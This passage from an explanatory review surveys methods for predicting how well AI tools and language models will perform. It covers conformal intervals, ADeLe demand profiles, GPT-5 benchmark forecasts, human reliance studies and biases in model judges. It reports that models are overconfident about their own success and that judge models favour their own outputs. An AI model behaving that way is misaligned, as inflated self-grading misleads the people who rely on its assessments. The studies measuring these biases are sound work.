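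A random forest can produce intervals that are too narrow if they are based on how much its trees' predictions differ. The trees may all predict nearly the same average score for a group of outputs even though the individual scores vary widely. For example, suppose 300 training outputs have the same number of distinct meanings, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Their average has a standard error of about 0.012, so a 95% interval for the average extends 0.023 on either side. A 95% interval for a single new score would have to extend about 0.39 on either side. The narrower interval would contain only about 9% of new scores.

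This would also explain why DegMat did so much better. With three outputs, the count of distinct meanings can only be one, two or three, so each tree averages over a large group. DegMat takes many values, so a tree can base its prediction on a few outputs with nearly the same value. The trees' predictions then vary almost as much as the scores do. Stated confidence probably has the same problem as the count of meanings, because language models tend to give the same few round numbers. Its 6% coverage is therefore weak evidence about how reliable the models' stated confidence is.

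The judge's narrow intervals look like ordinary overconfidence, which also appears when models estimate their own chance of success. The random forest can't explain them, because the judge wrote its own bounds. The judge's coverage was also almost the same with 16 examples as with four.

DegMat's coverage averaged 79%, but ranged from 71% for BERTScore on one question-answering dataset to 99% for the fluency of summaries, where the scores hardly differ.

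### Intervals with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* corrects the width of an interval by using errors on graded outputs that played no part in training. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied it to the scores that judges give. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n graded outputs and predict their scores.
2. Sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
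3. For 95% coverage, take the error at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Extend the interval by that amount on either side of each new prediction.

With 99 graded outputs, the method uses the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.31, a predicted score of 0.6 gets an interval from 0.29 to 0.91. When grades are whole numbers, such an interval can end between two grades, so Sheng and colleagues adjust its ends to fit the scale.

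The guarantee holds for any predictor, however poor, as long as the old and new outputs are *exchangeable*, which roughly means they come from the same mixture of tasks and tools. It fails under distribution shift, and it holds only for coverage across all requests, not for each kind of request.

The method also cannot make an inaccurate predictor useful. If DegMat's errors follow a bell curve, an RMSE of 0.14 requires a 95% interval that extends about 0.27 on either side of the prediction, spanning more than half the scale. For whether function calls work as intended, where the RMSE was 0.36, the interval would have to extend 0.7 on either side, covering nearly every possible score.

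### What 16 examples can teach

According to Hsu and colleagues, the regression's error levels off after only 16 graded outputs. This would make the regression cheap to set up for a new task, since it would need few reference answers, which are expensive to write for long texts.

The regression's RMSE was 0.17 with 4 examples, 0.18 with 8, and 0.17 with 16. It was 0.14 with the full training sets, which hold between about 850 and 9,000 outputs. Training on many more than 16 examples therefore reduces the error, although the curve looks flat up to 64, the most the researchers plotted.

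A simple calculation suggests what the regression learns from so few examples. If one predicts the average of n example scores every time, and the scores have standard deviation σ, then

RMSE = σ × √(1 + 1/n)

With σ at most 0.16, this gives an error of at most about 0.18 for 4 examples, 0.17 for 8, and somewhat under 0.17 for 16. These are nearly the same as the regression's errors. A handful of examples is enough to learn the typical score for a task, and that accounts for most of the regression's accuracy. Learning how the score depends on consistency appears to take many more examples.

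Sixteen examples are also too few for a conformal 95% interval. The method uses the 17th smallest error, which doesn't exist with 16 examples, so the interval has to cover the whole scale. A 95% interval needs at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19 it depends on the single largest error. A 90% interval needs at least nine.

### Predicting human grades

The eleventh dataset uses human grades instead of automatic scores, for existing GPT-4 answers from BiGGen Bench, the source of ToolMem's text tasks. On this dataset, the regression on confidence stated afterwards had an RMSE of 0.26, compared with 0.32 to 0.34 for the judge. An error of 0.26 is at least a full point on the benchmark's five-point scale. The gap in CRPS was smaller, at 0.21 for the regression and 0.22 to 0.24 for the judge.

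Hsu and colleagues see this as evidence that their methods also work for human grades. The evidence is thin, because the dataset has only one output per request and measuring consistency requires several. They could therefore test only stated confidence, which was among the weakest predictors of automatic scores. It is still unknown whether DegMat can predict what people think of a text. It might not, because the three outputs could agree on the facts and still share a style that readers dislike.

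### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

All these predictions are made after the model generates its output, and the ones based on consistency require several outputs. An agent that has to choose a language model before running it needs a different method, such as ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe and tested 15 language models on 63 tasks.

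ADeLe is a more elaborate version of the assessor, the second model that learns from another system's test results. It works in three stages:

1. A language model rates each question against 18 rubrics, each of which describes increasing levels of one demand, such as a form of reasoning or knowledge of a subject.
2. Each model under study answers the questions, and its graded answers show how its success rate falls as a demand rises. The level at which it succeeds half the time is its ability on that scale. The 18 abilities together form a profile.
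3. An assessor learns from these results to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, given the question's demand levels.

ADeLe's scales have written definitions, unlike the tensor model's unnamed skills, so a user can see that a model is likely to fail because it lacks, say, chemistry knowledge. But the assessor gets no information about any demand missing from the rubrics.

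A made-up example with two scales shows how the matching works:

| | Reasoning | Subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of a logic puzzle | 4 | 1 |
| Demand of a question about drug interactions | 2 | 4 |
| Model A's ability | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Model B's ability | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Let the chance of meeting one demand be σ(ability − demand), where σ is the S-shaped function from the tensor model. The chance is 50% when ability equals demand. For the puzzle, model A has a 31% chance of meeting the reasoning demand and a 96% chance of meeting the knowledge demand. If a correct answer requires meeting both, and the two are independent, model A's chance of answering correctly is 0.31 × 0.96 = 30%. Model B's is 0.62 × 0.69 = 43%, so B is the better choice.

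For the question about drug interactions, A's chance is 0.77 × 0.52 = 40%. B has ample reasoning ability but little of the knowledge, so its chance is 0.92 × 0.10 = 9%. Averaging the two abilities (3.65 for A and 3.15 for B) would have favoured A on both questions.

Multiplying the chances is a simplification, because strong knowledge may make up for weak reasoning when a model has seen a similar problem before. A trained assessor can learn such patterns from past results.

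ADeLe's assessors predicted success on individual questions better than assessors that used embeddings (lists of numbers that encode a text's meaning) or a language model fine-tuned on the questions. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data, probably because an embedding mostly records what a question is about. An assessor trained only on history questions has little basis for judging a chemistry question by its topic, but its training may have included questions that required the same amount of reasoning. In *PQPP*, BERT also generalized poorly to a new kind of image prompt.

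ADeLe predicts whether an answer will be right or wrong. Using it to predict the quality of a summary or a poster would require either training the assessor on scores or setting a pass mark, which discards the difference between a near miss and a complete failure. Its rubrics also describe what makes a question hard to answer, so they may not cover other reasons for failure, such as a poster being ugly.

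### A new model and 100 reference questions

A new model has no record of graded answers, and running it on thousands of questions is expensive. The 2024 paper *100 instances is all you need* uses the records of older models to reduce the work. The new model answers about 100 reference questions that the older models have also answered, and its pattern of right and wrong answers serves as a description of it. A single assessor, trained on all the older models, uses this description to predict whether the new model will get a new question right. Like ADeLe, it predicts before the model generates an answer and works only for answers graded right or wrong.

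On questions similar to those in training, the shared assessor was about as accurate as one trained on the new model's full results. Choosing the 100 reference questions at random worked as well as the more advanced selection methods the researchers tried. On unfamiliar kinds of question, predictions were worse and no method was consistently best. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' success is inherently hard to predict. ADeLe's later results suggest that part of the problem was how the assessor described the questions.

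### Estimating accuracy on a whole task

A 2023 estimator addresses the easier problem of predicting a model's average accuracy on a task with no labelled test questions. It concerns *in-context learning*, in which a model is given a few solved examples in its prompt and then handles new cases. A separate "meta-model" learns, from tasks with known accuracy, how accuracy relates to the model's confidence scores. For a new task, it needs only the confidence scores on unlabelled questions. The language model has to process those questions first, so the prediction is not made from the task alone.

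The researchers tested the meta-model in 12 settings, using 91 datasets and four language models. In ten settings, its estimates were at least as accurate as those from grading the language model's answers to 16 labelled questions. In two, they matched the accuracy of grading 128. On average, the method saved labelling 40 questions per task, and it beat every competing method in eight settings.

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 16 questions has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 40 questions and 4 points for 128. With an error of 11 points, a user can tell that a model is unsuited to a task, but usually can't distinguish a model with 70% accuracy from one with 75%. Labelling a few dozen questions is often practical, and the user could also use those labels to check whether the meta-model's estimate is badly wrong.

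## Forecasts made by language models and by people

Most of the predictors described so far learned from graded outputs of the tool they were predicting. When a tool or task is new, those grades may not exist, and a language model or a person has to forecast from general knowledge and perhaps a few examples. ToolMem's agent without a memory forecast poorly this way, but it ran on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger model from 2025, clearly beat a simple average at predicting benchmark scores in one test.

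### Predicting a benchmark score from a description

*Look Before You Leap* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can predict a benchmark score before anyone runs the benchmark. The test set, PRECOG, contains 2,290 published results. For each result, a language model described the task, data source, prompting method and scoring, but left out the dataset's name and all results. The forecaster reads this description and predicts the score from 0 to 100.

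In one of the tasks described, a model had to choose between two methods for solving differential equations. The equations were designed to look as if they needed the wrong method. The forecast was 32 and the actual score was 21.7. Guessing would have scored about 50, so the forecaster had correctly expected the equations to mislead the model.

The table shows errors on the 1,523 results from 2025.

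| Forecaster | MAE | Correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the actual scores | 23.0 | – |
| Nearest neighbours among the descriptions | 21.2 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B, an open model | 19.6 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 15.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 0.62 |

The average is a hard baseline to beat, because a real forecaster would not know it in advance. GPT-5 also beat the average for most individual metrics. It sometimes did worse than the average on precision and on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, because those scores vary little.

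If GPT-5's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval would extend about 30 points on either side of its forecast. Park and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to tell whether a model will score around 50 on a planned task or closer to 80. Under the same assumption, when the true score is 50, the forecast would be closer to 80 than to 50 about one time in five. Such forecasts are accurate enough to help decide whether a pilot study is worthwhile, but not to choose between two good tools.

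The test also varied the task much more than the tool, since nearly all the 2025 results were scores of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GPT-5's training data probably included many other results for both models. An agent choosing a tool has to compare several models, some of which may be new, on one task.

Park and colleagues also recruited six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, who each predicted 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions. Their MAE was 19.6, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for the average. GPT-5 beat the experts by about four standard errors, while the experts beat the average by only about one. The experts had no training in forecasting, and only one person forecast each result. Averaging several forecasts usually reduces the error, so a panel of experts might have come closer to GPT-5.

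### Keeping the answers out

A forecaster that has already seen a result can repeat it instead of predicting it, which researchers call *leakage*. Park and colleagues checked 30 descriptions for leakage and found no dataset names or results. They also tested GPT-5 on papers from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. Its error was 14.6 on these and 14.7 on older papers, so memorized results probably don't explain its accuracy.

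GPT-5 could still have recognized an old dataset from its description and remembered how other models did on it. About two-thirds of the 2025 results used datasets from earlier papers. The error was 14.7 on those results and 15.1 on results from papers that introduced a new dataset, so recognition can't have helped much.

Web search was a larger problem, since an audit found that GPT-5's built-in search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable. Replacing it with a search tool that blocked those papers lowered GPT-5's error slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0, but raised Qwen3's from 19.6 to 20.8.

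The strictest test used 79 results from 52 papers released between 5 and 23 September 2025. GPT-5 made its forecasts before search engines had indexed the papers, and the researchers discarded any forecast where it had found the paper anyway. The MAE was 15.0 without search and 14.0 with it, against 25.5 for the average. With only 79 results, the improvement from search could be due to chance, but the lead over the average is too large to be.

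*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes another control. A language model estimates a missing score from the target model's other scores and those of five similar models, once with the real names and once with neutral labels. Much more accurate estimates with the real names would suggest that the language model has memorized published results.

### Descriptions and early results

A task description is much less useful once some results are available. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of how well groups of AI research agents would eventually do on a task. Forecasts from the task description alone had 4.4 to 4.9 times the error of forecasts that also used the agents' progress so far, and they failed to identify which tasks had the most room for improvement. When the forecaster had the progress data, replacing the description with one for a different task made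 almost no difference.

Part of this gap arises because the target was the best result reached by a later point in the run. That result can't be worse than the current best, so the current best already gives a good first estimate. Even so, someone who can do a few trial runs should probably rely on them more than on a forecast from the description.

### How far AI forecasting has come

The PRECOG results are from 2025, and AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute,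 which runs a separate contest, reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

These contests cover general forecasting questions and don't test forecasts of tool quality. They are still a good reason to repeat PRECOG with current models, whose errors might be well below 14.6.

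### Models forecasting their own success

An agent deciding whether to do a job itself has to forecast its own grade. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, every model was overconfident about the 1,140 Python tasks, and more capable models were not generally better forecasters. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. Newer models were still overconfident in 2026, as the results on command-line tasks described earlier show.

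The researchers' experiment with paid contracts tested whether a record of past results helps. Each model received nine offers in a row, and its earlier decisions, work and results stayed in the prompt. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The expected profit per contract, in dollars, was therefore

profit = 0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

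A model that accepts every task earns nothing, while one that accepts all the solvable tasks and no others earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 15 cents.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to decline more offers. By the fifth contract it accepted about half, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and even after eight offers every model's average estimate was above 50%.

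In the researchers' experiment on longer software tasks, models estimated their chance of success again after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' estimates separated successes from failures best in the early steps, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they failed, and by the later steps their estimates were less informative than at the start. Several Sonnet models gave better estimates again when the researchers prompted them to reflect on their finished work.

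Barkan and colleagues expected models trained to reason at length to do better in this experiment, but those models did no better than the others. At least with these models, estimates made early in a job may be more useful than those made halfway through for deciding whether an agent should abandon it as hopeless.

### Rating effort instead of confidence

In a study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, models' ratings of their own effort and ability usually predicted failure better than their ratings of confidence did. The researchers prompted 12 models to rate seven aspects of their work from 1 to 10 after answering, including these three and how pleasant the task was. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers identified the best rating from the same results.

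Effort ratings were most informative on reasoning tasks, and confidence and ability ratings on recall tasks. Effort may be less informative on recall tasks because a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Combining all seven ratings improved the predictions further, but only when a statistical model learned the weights from graded answers. A simple average did worse than confidence alone.

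Ratings made after answering can't help an agent decide whether to attempt a task. In another experiment, six models could decline to answer hard questions, sometimes after reflecting on their confidence or the effort required. The table shows their accuracy on the questions they chose to answer.

| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Reflected on confidence | Reflected on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
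| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 |

Reflecting on effort instead of confidence raised Claude's percentage by 4.2 points and DeepSeek's by 1.2, but made almost no difference or a negative one for the other models. The table therefore doesn't support the substantial improvements across all the models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues report. A model can also raise this percentage by answering very few questions, so the number answered matters too.

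Gemini's ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but they had little effect on whether it answered. In such cases, a separate program that applies a cutoff to the rating might work better than leaving the decision to the model.

### Self-rated skill

A model can also forecast how well it will do on a whole task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested this on tables of data in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. In each task, a language model reads one row, such as a patient's medical details, and estimates the probability of an outcome. The researchers used 31 datasets and created 285 more tasks by hiding a different column for the model to predict. They measured success by AUROC.

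The researchers first had each model read a description of the task and rate its own skill or predict its own AUROC. These forecasts were unrelated to actual success for the three smaller models and somewhat related for GPT-4o. The spread of GPT-4o's probabilities over rows whose outcomes the researchers kept hidden predicted its success better than its forecasts did. Across the 31 original tasks, the spread accounted for 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's success and 27% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's.

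The spread of a model's predictions is informative because a model that gives every patient a 30% risk can't distinguish between them. If it gives half of them 10% and the other half 90%, the standard deviation is 0.4. On tasks where GPT-4o mini's standard deviation was at least 0.4, its average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 over all tasks. A large spread doesn't guarantee good performance, because extreme predictions can be wrong. Measuring the spread requires running the model on a sample of cases, but the cases don't need labels.

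The study also gives reason not to judge a tool by its success on related tasks. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and the rest was between tasks that used the same dataset. The share due to datasets rose to 53% after the researchers adjusted for some columns being hard for any method to predict. A model may therefore be strong in a particular subject, but its success on one question about a dataset is still weak evidence that it will do well on the next.

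### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a language model's answer to a single question. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey named no model. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

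Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT to predict which pairs would, and used it to choose most of the pairs for later rounds. BERT predicted changes on 492 new pairs with an AUROC of 0.81, so people generalize in fairly regular ways. It predicted that seeing a wrong answer changes an estimate in 46% of cases, compared with 32% for a right answer.

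These habits can leave users worse off with a more capable model. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user sees A's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The same user assumes that B can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each kind. B gets the 200 arithmetic and multivariable questions right and the 100 single-variable questions wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user would have been better off with A.

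To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' actual answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. Their score is

score = Σ (correct × belief + α × wrong × (1 − belief)) / Σ (correct + α × wrong)

where "correct" and "wrong" are 1 or 0, and belief is the predicted probability that people give to a correct answer. The weight α reflects the cost of mistakes. With α at 1, a user relies on the model whenever belief is at least 50%. With α at 99, the user requires 99%.

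| Model | 50% required | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and worst when it was very large. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them.

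This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With α at 99, the score is nearly the same as people's average doubt about the answers that the model gets wrong. People would give a wrong answer from either GPT-4 or Alpaca slightly more than a 60% chance of being right. The difference between the models is a point or two and could be noise, because it comes from 500 pairs of questions per model, most of which GPT-4 probably answered correctly. The formula also doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. The result therefore suggests that people might trust GPT-4's mistakes a little more, not that they would encounter more of them. Nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model.

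No one appears to have directly replicated the study with newer models. Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalizations to change as they become more familiar with the technology, so the survey data may already be out of date.

### Related experiments with people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people also project human ideas of difficulty onto AI. When a system fails at a task that is easy for humans, they take this as strong evidence that it is poor overall, and may reject a useful tool. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone with this expectation in effect gives each tool a single overall score, as the Bradley-Terry model does, and will miss the tasks on which a lower-scoring tool is better.

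Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied a tool closer to an image generator. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, and inserted one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. They paid a randomly drawn price if their bid was at least that high, so it was in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

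| Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

The last column shows the implied chance of success, which is the bid divided by the 50-cent reward. A 40-point drop in the success rate lowered this implied chance by only about 12 points. Participants had to write the prompts themselves and some may have disliked the risk, so the low bids don't prove that people underestimated the tool.

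Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux's results would suggest. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants had also seen a summary of the tool's success rate before bidding, which may have made individual errors less memorable. If so, showing people a tool's record could keep them from giving too much weight to one strange failure.

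### Comparing calibration

Few of these studies measured calibration, and those that did used different tests. Park and colleagues describe GPT-5's uncertainty in PRECOG as well calibrated, because the model's error was smaller when its reported confidence was higher. Its MAE on accuracy scores fell to 9.9 at high confidence. In the test on newly released papers, the 23 forecasts with confidence above 50% had an MAE of 9.3, compared with 14.0 for all 79 forecasts.

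GPT-5's confidence helps rank its forecasts by accuracy, but this does not show that it is calibrated. Testing calibration would require forecasts that can be right or wrong, such as 80% intervals, and a count of how often the actual scores fall inside them. The confident forecasts may also concern scores that are easier to predict. Comparing their error with that of always predicting the average score on the same results would show how much of their greater accuracy is due to GPT-5.

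Ren and colleagues measured the calibration of models' predictions about rows in a table, not about the models' own success. Calibration was poor, with a median ECE of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Within a task, the probabilities were often consistently too high or too low, so a small labelled sample could correct much of the error.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort ratings had low calibration error, but this might not hold for a different mix of tasks. Effort ratings are not probabilities, so the researchers had to rescale them to calculate the error, and the rescaled ratings happened to be close to the success rates on these tasks.

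The most direct evidence about people's forecasts comes from a small test by Vafa and colleagues with chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents saw one answer from either a person or a language model, without knowing which, and estimated whether the same source would answer another question correctly. Their estimates were better calibrated for people than for language models. When the source was a language model, higher confidence did not clearly go with more correct answers. Respondents might have done better if they had known they were judging a language model.

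None of these studies gave people and language models the same calibration test on the grades of generative tools. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which language models judged their own chances of success about as accurately as people judged theirs, or better. It would be straightforward to have both estimate, for each of a few hundred new prompts, the probability that a given image generator will produce a passing image, and then have human graders mark the images.

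## Audits of the graders: disagreement among people and bias in models

Any such test depends on the people who mark the images, and two people often mark the same image differently. This disagreement limits how accurate even a perfect predictor can appear. Language models used as judges add their own errors, some of which favour particular tools.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose every grade combines an opinion that all graders share with a personal deviation that varies at random. The *reliability* of the grades, R, is the share of their variation that comes from the shared opinion. It equals the correlation between two people who grade the same outputs. A predictor can at best know the shared opinion exactly, so

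highest possible correlation with one person's grades = √R

Averaging the grades of k people cancels some of the personal deviations and raises the reliability to

R for the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

The three annotators of *GenAI-Bench* had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, which is close to R for grades on a numerical scale. At that level of agreement, no predictor could have a correlation above about 0.85 with one annotator's grades, or above 0.94 with the average of all three. Disagreement also limits how low the mean absolute error can go. If the grades have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, each annotator's deviations from the shared opinion have a standard deviation of 0.63, and a predictor that matched the shared opinion exactly would still miss one annotator's grade by about 0.5 on average. ToolMem, which predicted one annotator's grade, had a mean absolute error of 0.97.

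The expected Brier score of 0.21 calculated earlier for an honest 70% forecast is the same kind of limit for pass or fail marks.

For some collections, the highest correlation a judge could reach with human grades is unknown. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4 Turbo's grades had a correlation of 0.623 with human grades, but only one person graded each of the 2,780 human-graded outputs, so nobody can calculate R, the agreement between people. The limit would be 0.71 if R were 0.5, which is close to GPT-4 Turbo's result, and 0.89 if R were 0.8, which is well above it.

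Experts also disagree with one another. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work from 44 occupations, experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

Ignoring ties, these figures imply that the best possible predictor would match one expert's choice between 71% and 82% of the time. The lower figure applies if experts are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and the higher figure applies if the majority is the same size in every comparison. The automatic grader's 66% is therefore 5 to 16 points below the limit, which is better than it sounds but may still leave room for improvement.

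### Ratings that follow expectations

What people hear about a tool can also affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a target image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, each read a page about the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

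Before using a model, people who expected a strong one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a weak one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. The model's description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 graded, but the model's actual strength did.

The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. A coefficient of 0.47 in the table means that when a predictor was one standard deviation higher, the change in ratings tended to be 0.47 standard deviations higher.

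| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence about working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure users' expectations at least as much as they measure the models.

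The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Participants rated a model as a whole after using it and did not grade single outputs. LMArena's voters compare anonymous answers, so a description can influence them only if they recognise the model. The same people also reported their expectations and gave the ratings, so both may reflect one general feeling. The measure of quality was noisy, which pulls its coefficients toward zero. One task could hardly distinguish the models because DALL-E 3 drew every image.

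Human raters who checked a sample of the finished work had a correlation of only 0.298 with one another. GPT-5's correlation with them was 0.301, so it matched a typical human rater but was still a poor guide to the raters' shared opinion. Because the raters disagreed so much, even a grader that captured their shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.55 (the square root of 0.298) with an individual rater. Dividing 0.301 by this maximum gives a correlation of about 0.55 between GPT-5's grades and the shared opinion, which means that its grades accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in that opinion.

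The effect of the descriptions on people's first ratings is well supported because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. Anyone building a record of grades should therefore hide the tools' names from the graders, since a predictor may otherwise learn the tools' reputations.

### Criteria that change during grading

Graders may also change their minds about what deserves a good grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine software practitioners who were setting up automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Grading the outputs helped the practitioners work out the criteria they needed for grading, and some criteria depended on which outputs they saw. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

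Someone grading posters might begin by failing any image with a crooked letter. After 50 posters with missing words, they might accept crooked letters as a minor fault. The early and late grades then follow different standards. If the early posters came from generator A and the late ones from B, B will score higher even if the two are equally good. Grading the outputs in random order prevents this bias, though the shifting standard still adds noise to the grades. Grading some early posters again at the end would show how far the standard moved.

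Nine people are enough to show that criteria drift happens, but too few to estimate how common it is. Drift also makes it harder to say which grade is correct. Graders may develop a better standard as they see more outputs, so their later grades may be the ones worth predicting.

### The main biases of judges

Random errors largely cancel out over many grades. A *bias* is an error that is consistently in the same direction, so collecting more grades from the same judge doesn't remove it.

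| Bias | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Favours an output because of its place in the comparison | It picks poster A when A comes first and poster B when B comes first |
| Length | Favours a longer output that adds nothing | It prefers a summary that makes each point twice |
| Self-preference | Overrates outputs from the same model | Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about a beekeeper who was not in the photograph |
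| Preference for particular models | Overrates or underrates another model's outputs | LLaVA-1.5 rated captions from its successor models more highly than most other judges did |
| Neglect of the image or text | Ignores part of the evidence | It gives an answer about a photograph nearly the same score after a black square replaces the photograph |

Researchers can detect position bias by swapping the order of two outputs, and length bias by padding one of them without changing its meaning. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) ran both tests on five judges that accept images. The judges differed widely in how often they kept the same preference after a swap, and padding affected them more than order did.

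Both tests keep the content the same, so any change in the verdict must be due to the judge. Lee and colleagues also found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores, but self-preference is harder to isolate because a model's answers may be better than those of other models.

### Separating self-preference from quality

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, including its own, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which gave 1,296,000 scores.

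A made-up example with three judges shows the idea:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for A's captions | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Average score for B's captions | 70 | 75 | 55 |

Judge A scores its own captions 10 points higher than B's. Judge C, which wrote neither set, also scores A's captions higher, but by 5 points, so half of A's lead may reflect real quality. Judge B scores its own captions 5 points higher than A's, while C scores them 5 points lower. B's result therefore differs from C's by 10 points and A's by only 5, so B is more biased relative to C, even though it gives its own captions a smaller lead. C's low scores for all captions don't affect this comparison, which uses only differences between scores.

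The actual procedure uses all 12 judges:

1. Average each judge's scores for each model's captions, which gives a table of 12 by 12.
2. Standardize each judge's averages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how generous the judges are and how much of the scale they use.
3. Standardize again across the judges for each model's captions. This removes the quality of the captions, as the judges collectively see it.

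A positive result means that a judge rates its own captions higher, relative to everyone else's, than the average judge rates those same captions. All 12 results were positive, both with and without the human captions. If there were no self-preference and each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen about once in 4,096 tries. With human captions available, the results ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. Human captions did not reliably reduce the bias. Without them, GPT-4o's result rose from 0.55 to 1.08, but Molmo's fell from 2.62 to 0.86.

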